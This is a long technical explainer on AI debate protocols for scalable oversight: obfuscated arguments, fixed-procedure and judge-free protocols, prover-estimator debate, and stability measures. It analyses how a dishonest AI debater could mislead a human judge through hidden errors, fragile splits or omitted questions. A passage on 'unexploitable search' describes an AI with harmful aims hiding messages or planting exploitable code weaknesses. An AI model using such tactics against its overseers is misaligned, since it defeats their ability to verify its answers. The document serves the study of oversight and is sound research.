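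Even a valid split may be useless, because the judge can choose questions that the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano expect obfuscated arguments to affect amplification for this reason. In the factoring example, a person who didn't know a better method might ask about ranges of possible factors, as a dishonest proposer would, but without meaning to deceive anyone. If the model guesses that each range contains no factor, it will be right about most ranges, but its answers together will wrongly imply that the number is prime.

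Without looking through the whole tree, the person can't always tell this case from a good split that leads to the right answer. If the model admitted that it didn't know, the person could try another split. But a model that has learned to give answers people accept may guess instead.

A large tree of honest helpers can also go wrong by favouring persuasive answers, even with no adversary. Suppose one helper far down the tree becomes convinced of something false and reports it as urgent, with a memorable argument. The person above passes it on because it sounds important, and so does the next. If thousands of helpers make occasional mistakes, the most persuasive mistakes are the most likely to reach the top.

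### Tests of splitting on people

Ought used a game called relay programming to explore how well people can share a problem. The puzzles resembled those of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. In one puzzle considered for the game, players are told that the digits of 345³ = 41,063,625 can be rearranged to give two other cubes, 384³ and 405³, and must find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. The person who proposed it expected to make little progress in ten minutes but thought they had a 75% chance of solving it in five hours.

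Each player worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it to the next player. No leader divided the work in advance, so every player had to decide what remained and what the next one should do.

One player later recalled receiving a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a definite task, such as writing a fast test for primes, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. In a less favourable second-hand account, people kept repeating each other's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone.

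Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. He thought the cube puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person, which is over 1,500 players at ten minutes each. For an easier puzzle, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would solve it without using the earlier notes.

These accounts suggest that the strong version of factored cognition fails for ordinary people under tight time limits, but they are recollections and give no success rates. The relay was also harder than HCH in one respect, because its players worked in a line and had to read what came before, while a helper in HCH receives one small question and can ignore the rest. The success with the prime test fits the weak version, since a player could do a well-chosen part even if they couldn't have chosen it themselves.

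Ought also ran experiments on *factored evaluation*, in which people assess structured arguments for claims about film reviews one step at a time. This is closer to debate because the evaluators are given an argument rather than having to find one.

Critics of splitting tasks think such experiments only confirm what companies show every day, that it is hard to divide a task well between people who know different things. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. If the owner could divide the task well, the two together should write as good a contract as an owner who is also a lawyer, but critics expect the owner who is also a lawyer to do considerably better. They make the same comparison between a product designer working with an engineer and a designer who can program. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and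 still have no general solution.

One explanation came from an engineer on whose projects the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to realise that the customer needed something different. Ten people could manage by talking constantly until they all understood much of the project. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed, because nobody would have known enough to see these connections.

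Shah and others reply that a tree of AI systems differs from a company. Its members can be copies of one model with the same aim, and they can work out a method for sharing tasks once and use it everywhere. The tree can also be far larger. If each helper asks two subquestions, 100 levels contain about 10³⁰ helpers, so brute-force methods that no company could try might work. The critics answer that start-ups of about 20 people who broadly share a goal still have trouble coordinating, and that organisations tend to work worse as they grow.

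The comparison with companies is better evidence against letting the judge choose than against debate. The business owner doesn't know enough law to ask the lawyer the right questions. In debate, the lawyer would propose the questions and the owner would only check the answers. But the engineer's account is a problem for debate too. If the reason for a decision depends on many connected facts, there may be no tree whose leaves a layperson can check separately, and then even the weak version fails.

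### Asking the proposer for another split

One compromise lets the proposer split the claim but allows the judge to ask for a different split. In the factoring example, the judge could reject the ten intervals and ask for the steps of the Miller–Rabin test. The proposer would then have to falsify a step, and the opponent could quickly find the false step by recomputing every step.

The judge has to know that a better split exists, but the opponent can suggest one. The judge then only has to decide whether the request is reasonable, which is easier than inventing the split. In a physics debate, for example, the opponent could ask for an argument about energy instead of a complicated one about forces.

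A dishonest opponent can misuse this power by asking for something an honest proposer can't provide. Suppose a drug is safe and researchers understand its effects well, but only one small trial has included patients over 65. If the opponent asks for a split by trial, the proposer can't make its case. If the judge treats the failure as a loss, it rejects a true claim. If the proposer may refuse without penalty, a dishonest proposer can refuse whenever the new split would expose it. The judge could treat a refusal as some evidence against the claim, but would need to know how often honest proposers refuse.

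### Letting each debater propose a split

The other compromise gives each debater its own tree. An opponent who can't find the error in the proposer's argument can then present a better argument for the opposite answer. But a dishonest debater can use its own tree to avoid scrutiny, as Demski showed with a debate about 2 + 2.

The honest debater says that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The dishonest debater doesn't dispute any of these steps. It says that 2 + 3 = 6 and that 2 + 2 must be one less, so the answer is 5. If the judge asks about 2 + 3, the dishonest debater can say that 2 + 4 = 7 and subtract 1 again. It can continue this way forever, so the debate never reaches a claim that the judge checks directly. Demski noted that the structured rules of Barnes and colleagues don't prevent this, because they let a debater focus on its own claims or answer objections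 to them without attacking the other side's.

Shah's remedy is to explore both trees in parallel, which doubles the work. The increase stays this small only if each debater splits its own tree. If both could offer a rival split for every subclaim, the number of paths would double at each level and reach 1,024 after ten levels.

The debate also needs a depth limit, so that the endless argument for 5 eventually fails. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that under such a limit, an answer with a short enough tree will beat one whose tree never reaches a leaf the judge can check. But an honest answer that needs a tree deeper than the limit may still lose.

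A rival tree from the opponent can make the judge less willing to accept an obfuscated argument, though it doesn't refute the argument. Suppose the proposer's claim is false, but neither debater can find a flaw in the other's tree. With only the proposer's tree, the judge would probably accept the claim. With both, the judge has two unrefuted arguments for opposite answers and knows that at least one is wrong. However, a dishonest opponent can create the same deadlock against a true claim by building an obfuscated tree of its own. Allowing rival splits may therefore improve soundness but reduce completeness.

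### How to test whether the proposer has less control

An experiment could measure how much a proposer gains by choosing the split. Researchers would take claims they know to be true or false and find several valid splits for each. The proposer would choose the split freely in some debates and have to defend a randomly drawn valid split in others. The gain is the difference in how often it wins with false claims. If it won 40% of the time with a free choice and 25% with a random split, choosing the split would have raised its win rate by 15 percentage points.

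The researchers could then add each compromise to the debates with a free choice. If the proposer's success with false claims fell from 40% to 28% when the judge could request another split, this option would have removed most of the advantage. But this would be an improvement only if true claims still won about as often, because a judge who became suspicious of everyone would also accept fewer false claims.

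The judge must have the same total reading time in every arrangement. Otherwise, a second tree might help only because the judge read twice as much. The proposers also need practice and a reward for winning, since people who have never tried to build an obfuscated argument may not show how well the method resists one. The judge should know little about the subject, because an expert might request the right split and we would not learn whether a layperson could.

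## What changes if the split is fixed in advance?

If everyone agrees on a procedure before the debate starts, neither the debaters nor the judge chooses the split. The procedure can be a computer program or a plan in ordinary language, and the only subclaims are that the proposer carried out each step correctly. To defend a false answer, the proposer has to get a step wrong, and the opponent can find that step by following the same procedure. This prevents obfuscated arguments. But both debaters have to carry out the whole procedure, and whoever wrote it has decided which questions matter.

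### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2023 version *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the honest debaters and the judge. In their model, the procedure is a program of T steps, some of which require a human judgment, modeled as an *oracle*, a source of yes-or-no answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. All parties know the program.

1. The proposer runs the program and writes out the result of every step.
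2. The opponent runs it too, then names one step that it thinks the proposer got wrong and the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those results and checks that one step, asking a person if the step needs human judgment. The proposer wins if the step is right.

Suppose 12,000 patients over 65 took a drug for a year, and doctors filed 200 reports of harm, each about a different patient. The plan is to label each report as serious or not, count the serious ones and compare the total with 120, the safety limit of 10 per 1,000 patients. In fact, 150 reports are serious, so the drug is unsafe. To claim it is safe, a proposer has to mislabel at least 30 reports or get the count or the comparison wrong. The opponent labels all 200 reports itself and picks one where its label differs from the proposer's. The judge reads only that report.

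If the proposer's final answer is false, an honest opponent can always name a wrong step. The proposer's record must differ somewhere from a correct run, and the first entry that differs doesn't follow from the ones before it. If the answer is true and the record correct, the opponent has no wrong step to name. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The factoring trick fails when the program is fixed in advance, because the proposer would have to write out the whole search for factors instead of just listing intervals. Nobody can run a program that long, so the debaters have to agree on one they can run, such as the Miller–Rabin test.

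For a program of T steps, each debater needs time proportional to about T log T, but the number of questions the judge asks people doesn't grow with T. With a million steps, each debater does roughly 20 million operations and a person answers at most one question. The debaters also need human judgments to run the program, but they predict what a person would say instead of asking. During training, people settle the disputed step. After training, the debate still runs, but without people, and users trust the proposer's answer unless the opponent points out a flaw.

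Both debaters have to compute the whole record. The proposer has to write every step because the opponent may name any of them, and the opponent has to run the program to know which one to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their result therefore covers only answers that a person could verify by reading the whole record. The same limit applies when debaters write out their full arguments beforehand.

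A fixed circuit also allows a shorter debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) describes a debate in which the debaters trace a single route through the circuit instead of writing out every gate's value. One debater claims that the output is 0. If the last gate is an AND gate, that claim requires one of its inputs to be 0, and the debater names which one. If this input comes from an OR gate, the other debater names one of the OR gate's inputs and claims it is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads about one bit per level, or about 1,000 bits for a circuit of a million gates and 1,000 levels, compared with 23 when the proposer writes out everything. The debaters write much less, but they still have to know the gates' values to choose the right route.

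### When people disagree about a step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover procedures in which human judgments vary from person to person. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results statistically.

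People may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so the proposer must state the probability that a person would find one, for example 3/4. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which gives a result neither of them can rig. If it is at most 3/4, the study is recorded as flawed. If the opponent thinks 3/4 is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to many people. The proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

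Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long program. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the program to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the chance of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every human question, the chance that the whole program answers "yes" changes by at most Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² rather than the program's length.

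That number can still be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million answers to one disputed question, because the judge has to measure a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would presumably accept less precision. The protocol also guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5, so the designers would have to repeat the debate to be confident in the result.

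The result also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are right. If most people make the same mistake about a study, the protocol confirms the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what debate can verify when people answer some questions wrongly.

### Doing without the opponent

If the procedure is fixed in advance, the judge may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt both that two AI models will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. Their protocols have only a proposer and a judge, who agree at the start on a circuit that can include questions to an oracle such as human judgment.

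No such protocol works for every circuit. If the output depends on every human answer being right, a judge with no opposing debater has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which a few checks are enough.

One condition is *robustness*. A circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false output then requires many false answers, and random checks will probably find one. The order of events matters:

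1. The proposer runs the circuit, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a short code computed from the whole record. It can't change the record later without breaking the cryptography.
2. It proves, with a short cryptographic proof, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them against human judgment.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, a judge who checks 2/ε random answers misses all the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. In the drug example, the proposer has to mislabel at least 30 of the 200 reports, or 15%. A judge who checks 14 random reports misses all the false labels about 10% of the time, and one who checks 28 misses them all about 1% of the time.

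But suppose 121 reports are serious, just over the limit. The proposer has to mislabel only one, and a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. An opponent who had labelled all the reports would find it right away, so a second debater is most useful when the answer depends on a few judgments. Robustness also has to hold for every input, so a plan that counts serious reports is not robust if even one drug it might be used on is this close to the limit.

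Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This makes an honest mistake less likely to matter, but it doesn't help when the count is close. If five people label each of the 200 reports, the proposer has to falsify three of 1,000 answers, a smaller share than one in 200.

The other condition is that the oracle's answers follow a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula that uses only fairly low powers of its input. Chen and colleagues show that a single question to the oracle is then enough. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so checking one point chosen at random from a million has at least a 99.9% chance of telling them apart.

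The proposer encodes its questions as one polynomial and its answers as another, and commits to both. The judge picks a random point, asks the proposer for the value of each polynomial there, and checks with the oracle that the second value is the right answer to the first. A single false answer makes the proposer's answer polynomial differ from the correct one at almost every point, so the judge will almost certainly notice, even if the circuit isn't robust.

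This condition is hard to apply to human judgment. The random point almost never corresponds to a real question, and a person can't say whether a meaningless string describes a serious harm. The condition suits a database better because a standard method turns any database into a low-degree polynomial. But the value at a random point can depend on every entry, so the judge needs a trusted source to compute it.

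Under either condition, the proposer still has to run the whole circuit. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in experiments, and they say future work should find out which real oversight tasks are robust. They also leave open the case where the judge has no description of the computation, which includes tasks that people don't know how to do.

### Who writes the procedure?

These protocols show only that the proposer followed the procedure. Their theorems assume that following it correctly always gives the right answer. A mathematician can prove this for a question about prime numbers, but for a question about a drug, somebody has to decide which questions the procedure should ask.

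Suppose the company that makes the drug drafts a checklist, and the drug counts as safe for patients over 65 if the answer to every question is yes:

- Did the trials assign patients to the drug at random?
- Did at least 1,000 patients over 65 take it?
- Did independent doctors review every report of harm?
- Did the drug seriously harm at most 10 in 1,000 of these patients during the trials?

All four answers are yes, but the trials lasted only eight weeks. "Safe" refers to harm within a year, and this drug starts to damage the heart in the fourth month. Whoever drafted the checklist took no part in the debate but decided its result by leaving out a question about how long the trials lasted. Even an opponent who knows about the heart damage can't point to a wrong answer, so an honest proposer and a perfect judge will approve a dangerous drug.

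Whoever writes the plan can also steer the result with a choice that looks reasonable. The caffeine plan includes only trials that lasted at least six weeks. If caffeine helped students for a few days and then stopped working, this plan would show no benefit, while a plan that included one-day trials might show a large one. A debate under either plan could only check whether the proposer had followed it.

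Someone who writes a checklist before seeing a particular drug can't tailor it to that drug, as a proposer could, and other people have time to inspect it for gaps. A regulator could use one checklist for hundreds of drugs and spread the cost of a careful review over all of them. But reuse gives proposers time to study the checklist too. A model trained on thousands of debates under the same checklist could learn which false claims pass, and each gap would remain until somebody revised the list.

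One repair is to add the question "Does this list leave out anything that would change the answer?" The opponent could then bring up the eight weeks, as it could in meta-debate, but the judge would have to answer a much broader question than the others on the list.

Another repair is to fix less in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version in which the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and the proposer writes the plan and a justification for it. The fixed procedure checks that each step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. In the drug example, the opponent could object that nothing in the justification supports stopping after eight weeks. The proposer again chooses the split, but it has to write out the plan and the justification in full, so it can't rely on a search that nobody can finish. Li and colleagues fix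 even less in advance, only the combining rule.

### Choosing among equally good splits

Several procedures may pass every test the designers can apply, and whoever picks one could do so for a hidden reason. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) study this problem for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing code or giving research advice. They call the choices such a task leaves open *free parameters*. An AI system with harmful aims could use them to hide messages, or to leave weaknesses in code that it can exploit later, while each answer still scores well.

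Choosing at random among the high-scoring answers would prevent this, but Pfau and Irving expect that to be infeasible in most cases. Rewarding variety isn't enough, because a model can vary things that don't matter, such as variable names in its code. They propose a game between two AI players, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil", and Alice then gives an answer. Alice wins if the test doesn't label her answer evil. Otherwise, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that scores about as well and isn't labeled evil. Bob can therefore target any habit of Alice's.

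Pfau and Irving don't discuss splits, so applying their game to splits is an inference. Suppose the drug claim can be split equally well by organ, by trial or by mechanism, but the mechanism split favours the proposer because the judge knows no pharmacology. If the proposer always chooses that split, Bob can label it evil, offer the trial split instead and win every time. If the proposer chooses each split a third of the time, Bob wins only a third of the time, whichever split he labels evil. The proposer therefore does best by choosing at random, and gets the mechanism split in only a third of debates.

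With three known splits, though, the designers could pick one at random themselves. The game would be useful when nobody can list the good splits, but then it has two problems. First, it needs a score that distinguishes good splits from bad ones, and the judge often can't tell whether a split is valid. Second, a random choice is only as good as the typical split. In the factoring example, there are so many ways to place the boundaries between ten intervals that a proposer choosing uniformly at random would almost always pick a split with an error that nobody can find.

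Bob could counter this by labelling every split into intervals as evil, if the rules allow a test that broad. Pfau and Irving suggest using only tests that a short prompt can describe, and this test would probably qualify.

The guarantee is weak even for the tasks Pfau and Irving had in mind. They assume that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar score. With unlimited computing power, the game then makes at least half of Alice's answers good. A commenter objected that Bob could also label good answers evil, and so make an Alice who would otherwise give only good answers give bad ones half the time. The reply was that a random choice among high-scoring answers should nearly always be good. That may be true of research advice, but the intervals suggest it can be false of splits. Pfau and Irving say it isn't clear whether the game works with limited computing power, and report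 no experiments. The method also targets harm that builds up over many answers, so it would give little protection for a single important decision.

### Comparing the three arrangements

The figures below for fixed splits come from the theorems, while those for judge-chosen splits rest on informal arguments. The q^d figure for debater-chosen splits assumes that the proposer may offer fragile splits. Li and colleagues show that forbidding fragile splits can make this figure much smaller.

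| | Debater chooses | Judge chooses | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must know what** | The proposer must know a split that the judge can check, and the opponent must be able to find a flaw in it | The judge must know which questions matter | The author must know which questions settle the claim, and the debaters must be able to answer all of them |
| **Main exploit** | Hiding an error where nobody can find it, or misleading the judge with true subclaims | Giving answers that lead the judge to ask the wrong questions | Leaving out the decisive question |
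| **Cost to the debaters** | Low for a dishonest proposer, but up to about q^d debates for an opponent who can only guess | Answering whatever the judge asks, however hard | Carrying out all T steps, in time proportional to about T log T |
| **Cost to the judge** | Following one path and checking one leaf | Thinking of the subquestions at every level | Checking one step, or collecting a number of answers that grows with K² if people disagree; about 2/ε checks if there is no opponent and the procedure is robust |

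## Can the rules make a debater lose for choosing a fragile split?

Random checks are more likely to expose a false argument if it must contain many errors. For this reason, two protocols that let the proposer choose the subclaims penalise a split that a few errors could overturn. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this through the debaters' rewards. In an October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, the opponent tests each split, and the proposer loses if a split fails.

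### Measuring fragility

Suppose twelve trials have studied whether a drug is safe for patients over 65, and everyone agrees that the drug counts as safe if more than half of them were sound and favourable. The proposer says eight were. If the drug is in fact unsafe, at least two of those eight answers must be wrong, because one error would still leave seven favourable trials. An opponent who picks one of the eight at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error. If the rule instead required all twelve trials to be sound and favourable, and the proposer said they were, one error would be enough to overturn the result, and a random pick might have only a 1/12 chance of finding it.

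*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, extends this reasoning to any combining rule. The idea comes from query complexity, which studies how much of its input an algorithm has to look at. Take a split and the proposer's answers to its subclaims. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all the proposer's answers would change the result. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that anyone can achieve:

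ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where Σ_{B containing *i*} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

In the drug example, the eight favourable trials can form four separate pairs. Each pair is a sensitive block and can have a weight of 1, for a total of 4. The measure is "fractional" because blocks may also overlap and share weight. If at least two of three trials must be favourable and all three are, any two of them form a sensitive block. Each of the three pairs then gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 1.5.

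This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a *dual*, a matching minimisation problem with the same answer. Here, the dual gives a weight t_i of at least 0 to each subclaim:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, where Σ_{*i* in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

If each of the eight favourable trials has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have a weight of 0, the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1, because each block contains at least two of the eight. The total weight is again 4, which proves that no solution to the first problem can do better than 4. The opponent can also use the dual weights to decide where to look, by picking each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

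| Combining rule | Favourable answers | Fewest errors that overturn the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 12 of 12 | 1 | 12 |
| More than half must hold | 12 of 12 | 6 | 2 |
| More than half must hold | 8 of 12 | 2 | 4 |
| More than half must hold | 7 of 12 | 1 | 7 |
| More than half must hold | 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 |
| More than half must hold | 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |

When q subclaims must all hold and the proposer says they do, ρ = q. Under majority rule, when two thirds of a large number of studies support a claim, ρ is about 4. Li and colleagues contrast this with a proposer who says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim. One bad paper would reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

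The value of ρ depends on the proposer's answers as well as on the rule. If a proposer argues that a claim is false because one of its twelve required subclaims is false, ρ is only 1, since the conclusion changes only if that one answer is wrong. A long chain of required steps is therefore fragile only for a proposer who argues that the claim is true.

### Stability and its correction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the same idea as *stability*. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combining rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρε. They prove that the smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers.

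For example, suppose each answer about the twelve trials has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. With eight favourable trials, the result has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, which it reaches if the errors come in the four pairs described above, each pair fails 5% of the time, and no two pairs fail at once. With twelve required subclaims, the chance can reach 60%. With 50 favourable papers out of 99, a 2% chance of error in each can make the result certain to be wrong.

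An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who also co-wrote the October protocol, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. The old definition limited errors in each subclaim's *conditional* probability (its chance of being true given the answers to earlier subclaims), while the new one limits errors in its *marginal* probability (its overall chance of being true).

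The two definitions differ when errors occur together. An opponent might give a 10% chance that all twelve favourable answers are wrong and a 90% chance that none is. Its marginal probability for each subclaim is then off by only 10 percentage points. But given that the first answer is wrong, it says all the others must be wrong too, so those conditional probabilities are off by 100 points.

The correction makes stability harder to use. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the original protocol, described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim gives, say, 95% confidence in the claim, so doubt shrinks at each step up the tree. Under the corrected definition, no split can guarantee that doubt shrinks, because ρ is never below 1 when errors can change the result. Even with twelve favourable trials out of twelve, 10% doubt about each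 can become 20% doubt about the claim.

The announcement also reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, using majority votes to cancel errors, but that proof relied on the old definition. Majority votes still help under the new definition, but with many studies they can't bring ρ much below 2.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

The opponent in prover-estimator debate only estimates probabilities, and the proposer looks for mistakes in them. The full procedure has six steps.

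1. The proposer says whether the original claim is true. The opponent gives the probability that it is true. The system draws "true" or "false" with that probability and pays the proposer a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the opponent's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The opponent gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
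4. The system draws a set of answers using these probabilities and applies the combining rule. If the result tends to differ from the opponent's earlier probability in the direction the proposer named, the proposer gains on average. If it tends to differ in the other direction, the proposer loses.
5. The proposer picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and this becomes the current claim.
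6. After d splits, the judge answers the current claim directly. The proposer gains or loses according to how far the opponent's probability was from the judge's answer and whether the proposer named the right direction.

The game is zero-sum, and the weight on the reward grows by a factor of ρ at each stage. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the initial reward has a weight of 1/64, the check at the first split 1/16, the check at the second 1/4, and the judge's answer 1.

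This growth stops the opponent from profiting by lying early. Suppose the claim is true, the proposer says so, and the opponent dishonestly gives it a 20% chance. An honest opponent would have said 100%, so the lie lowers the proposer's average initial reward by 0.8/64, or 0.0125. The proposer then says that 20% is too low and offers a split with ρ = 4.

The opponent's probabilities for the subclaims must now imply about 20% for the claim, or it will be penalized for the inconsistency. For the implied probability to be 80 points off, the opponent has to be at least 20 points off on some subclaim. The proposer picks the subclaim with the largest error. At the next split, the opponent must be at least 5 points off on some subclaim, and it then loses at least 0.05 when the judge answers. Becoming honest at the first split doesn't help, because the opponent then loses 0.8/16 = 0.05 for contradicting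 itself. Either way, it loses four times what it gained from the original lie.

### Why hiding one error earns little

The same rules change what happens to the factoring argument, in which both debaters know that a number N isn't prime but can't find its factors. Suppose the debate has only two splits. The proposer claims that N is prime, and the opponent gives this a 0% chance, so the proposer gets no initial reward. The proposer then lists ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

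The opponent says that exactly one interval contains the smaller factor and that each interval is equally likely to contain it, so it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These answers always imply that N isn't prime, which is consistent with its earlier 0%. The proposer picks an interval, says that 90% is too low, and divides the interval into ten again. The opponent now gives each smaller interval a 99% chance of containing no factor, which is also consistent with its earlier answers.

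The proposer picks one of these and says that 99% is too low. About 99 times in 100, the judge finds no factor and the proposer earns 0.01. Otherwise the judge finds it and the proposer loses 0.99, so on average the proposer earns nothing. In a debate where the opponent had to pick the false interval, the same proposer would have won 99 times in 100. In the general version from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of q subclaims has a hidden error, and an opponent who spreads its doubt evenly is usually off by only 1/q, and by at most 1/q² after a second split.

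The opponent can do this because it can express doubt without locating the error. A proposer that doesn't know where the error is can't reliably say which estimates are wrong. Similarly, if a pull request were full of bugs that nobody could find, the reviewer could give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the coder couldn't reliably show that any of those probabilities was too low.

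### What the theorem says and what it costs

The theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, assumes that the proposer can answer every subclaim in the tree, as described earlier, and that its splits are ρ-stable. Each condition must hold on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest proposer earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the opponent does and however much computing power it has. The proposer needs only one stable split for each claim, even if most possible splits are unstable.

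Soundness requires neither condition. For every proposer, there is an opponent that keeps the proposer's average reward below *c*/ρ^(d+1) + η, where *c* is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly and η is a chosen margin. A proposer that is always wrong therefore earns at most about η, even if all its splits are fragile and nobody can answer its subclaims.

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct an opponent whose probabilities the proposer can't tell from the truth. They start with an opponent that considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a simple test that uses the proposer's strategy can distinguish the opponent's estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove the difference. They show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. But nobody can carry out the process, because each adjustment requires the true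 answers. The proof shows that a good opponent exists and isn't much larger than the proposer, but training still has to find it.

One debate takes on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²

uses of the debaters' strategies, where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential term arises because the opponent must give a probability to each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 when q = 2, but about 800 billion when q = 12. A debate about 99 papers is out of the question under this bound, although a majority of many papers is the kind of evidence that makes an argument stable.

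The margin η also makes the bound large. It has to be smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), or the payoffs won't separate honest proposers from dishonest ones. With ρ = 4 and two splits, setting η to 1% of the honest reward makes 1/η² about 41 million. This term grows like ρ^(2d), so the bound is smaller than the q^d leaves of the full tree only when ρ² is less than q and the tree is deep. The bound is an upper limit, so a trained opponent might need much less.

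### Testing each split directly

Li and colleagues replace the opponent's estimates with a test. Before the debate, all parties agree on the combining rule, the depth d and a limit ρ. Each round then has three steps:

1. The proposer splits the current claim and answers every subclaim. If the combining rule turns these answers into something other than the proposer's answer to the current claim, the proposer loses.
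2. The opponent solves the dual linear program for these answers. If the fractional block sensitivity is above ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights, and the debate continues with it.

After d rounds, the judge answers the last subclaim, and the proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's. The opponent can't cheat at the second step by calling a stable split fragile, because anyone can add up the weights and check that they meet the conditions.

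Suppose only six of the twelve trials were favourable, so the drug doesn't count as safe, and the limit is ρ = 4. A proposer who wants to call it safe would like to lie about only one trial, but claiming seven favourable trials gives ρ = 7, and the proposer loses at once. Claiming eight passes the test, but two of the eight claims are lies, so the opponent has a 1/4 chance of picking one. Claiming twelve lowers ρ to 2, but half of the claims are lies, so the opponent's chance rises to 1/2. The proposer can therefore make the argument look more robust only by lying about more trials, which makes the opponent more likely to pick a lie.

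To prove the bound for other rules, suppose the proposer's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims it answers wrongly. B can't be empty, because in a valid split, correct answers to all the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim. Reversing the answers in B makes every answer correct, which changes the result, so B is a sensitive block and its dual weights sum to at least 1. All the dual weights sum to at most ρ, since the split passed the test. The opponent therefore picks a member of B with probability at least 1/ρ.

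If it does, the proposer has to defend another wrong answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the proposer loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64 per debate, so 300 debates would catch a wrong answer more than 99% of the time. A tree with 99 subclaims at each split has 970,299 leaves at that depth, but the number of debates needed doesn't depend on the number of leaves. In general, about ρ^d log n debates make the chance of missing a wrong answer very small.

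The opponent needs to know only the combining rule and the proposer's answers, not which subclaim is false. It can work out the weights by hand for a majority vote, but an unfamiliar rule could be much harder. With 20 subclaims, there are more than a million sets that might be sensitive blocks.

The condition also generalises the robustness that Chen and colleagues require. Li and colleagues show that this robustness keeps ρ low at a single split. The October protocol can put more weight on the subclaims that matter most instead of checking answers uniformly at random, and the proposer can build the tree as the debate proceeds instead of fixing the whole computation at the start.

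### Why a better protocol would need something new

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree if it treats human judgment as a *black box*, the kind of oracle described earlier.

The proof holds even if the judge can see the whole tree, work with an honest opponent, question the proposer and choose each leaf after seeing the earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any way of choosing *m* leaves to check, there is a set of leaves whose answers would change the result, but the judge has only about an *m*/ρ^d chance of checking any of them. If the judge checks none of them, it can't distinguish the true claim from the false one.

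Li and colleagues find such a set by starting with the weights in the first linear program and drawing a sensitive block with probability proportional to its weight. Each subclaim appears in the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so however the judge divides its attention, at least one block receives at most a 1/ρ share. Repeating this at every level gives a set of leaves that receives at most a 1/ρ^d share. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a judge must check at least 52 leaves to be right at least 90% of the time in both cases.

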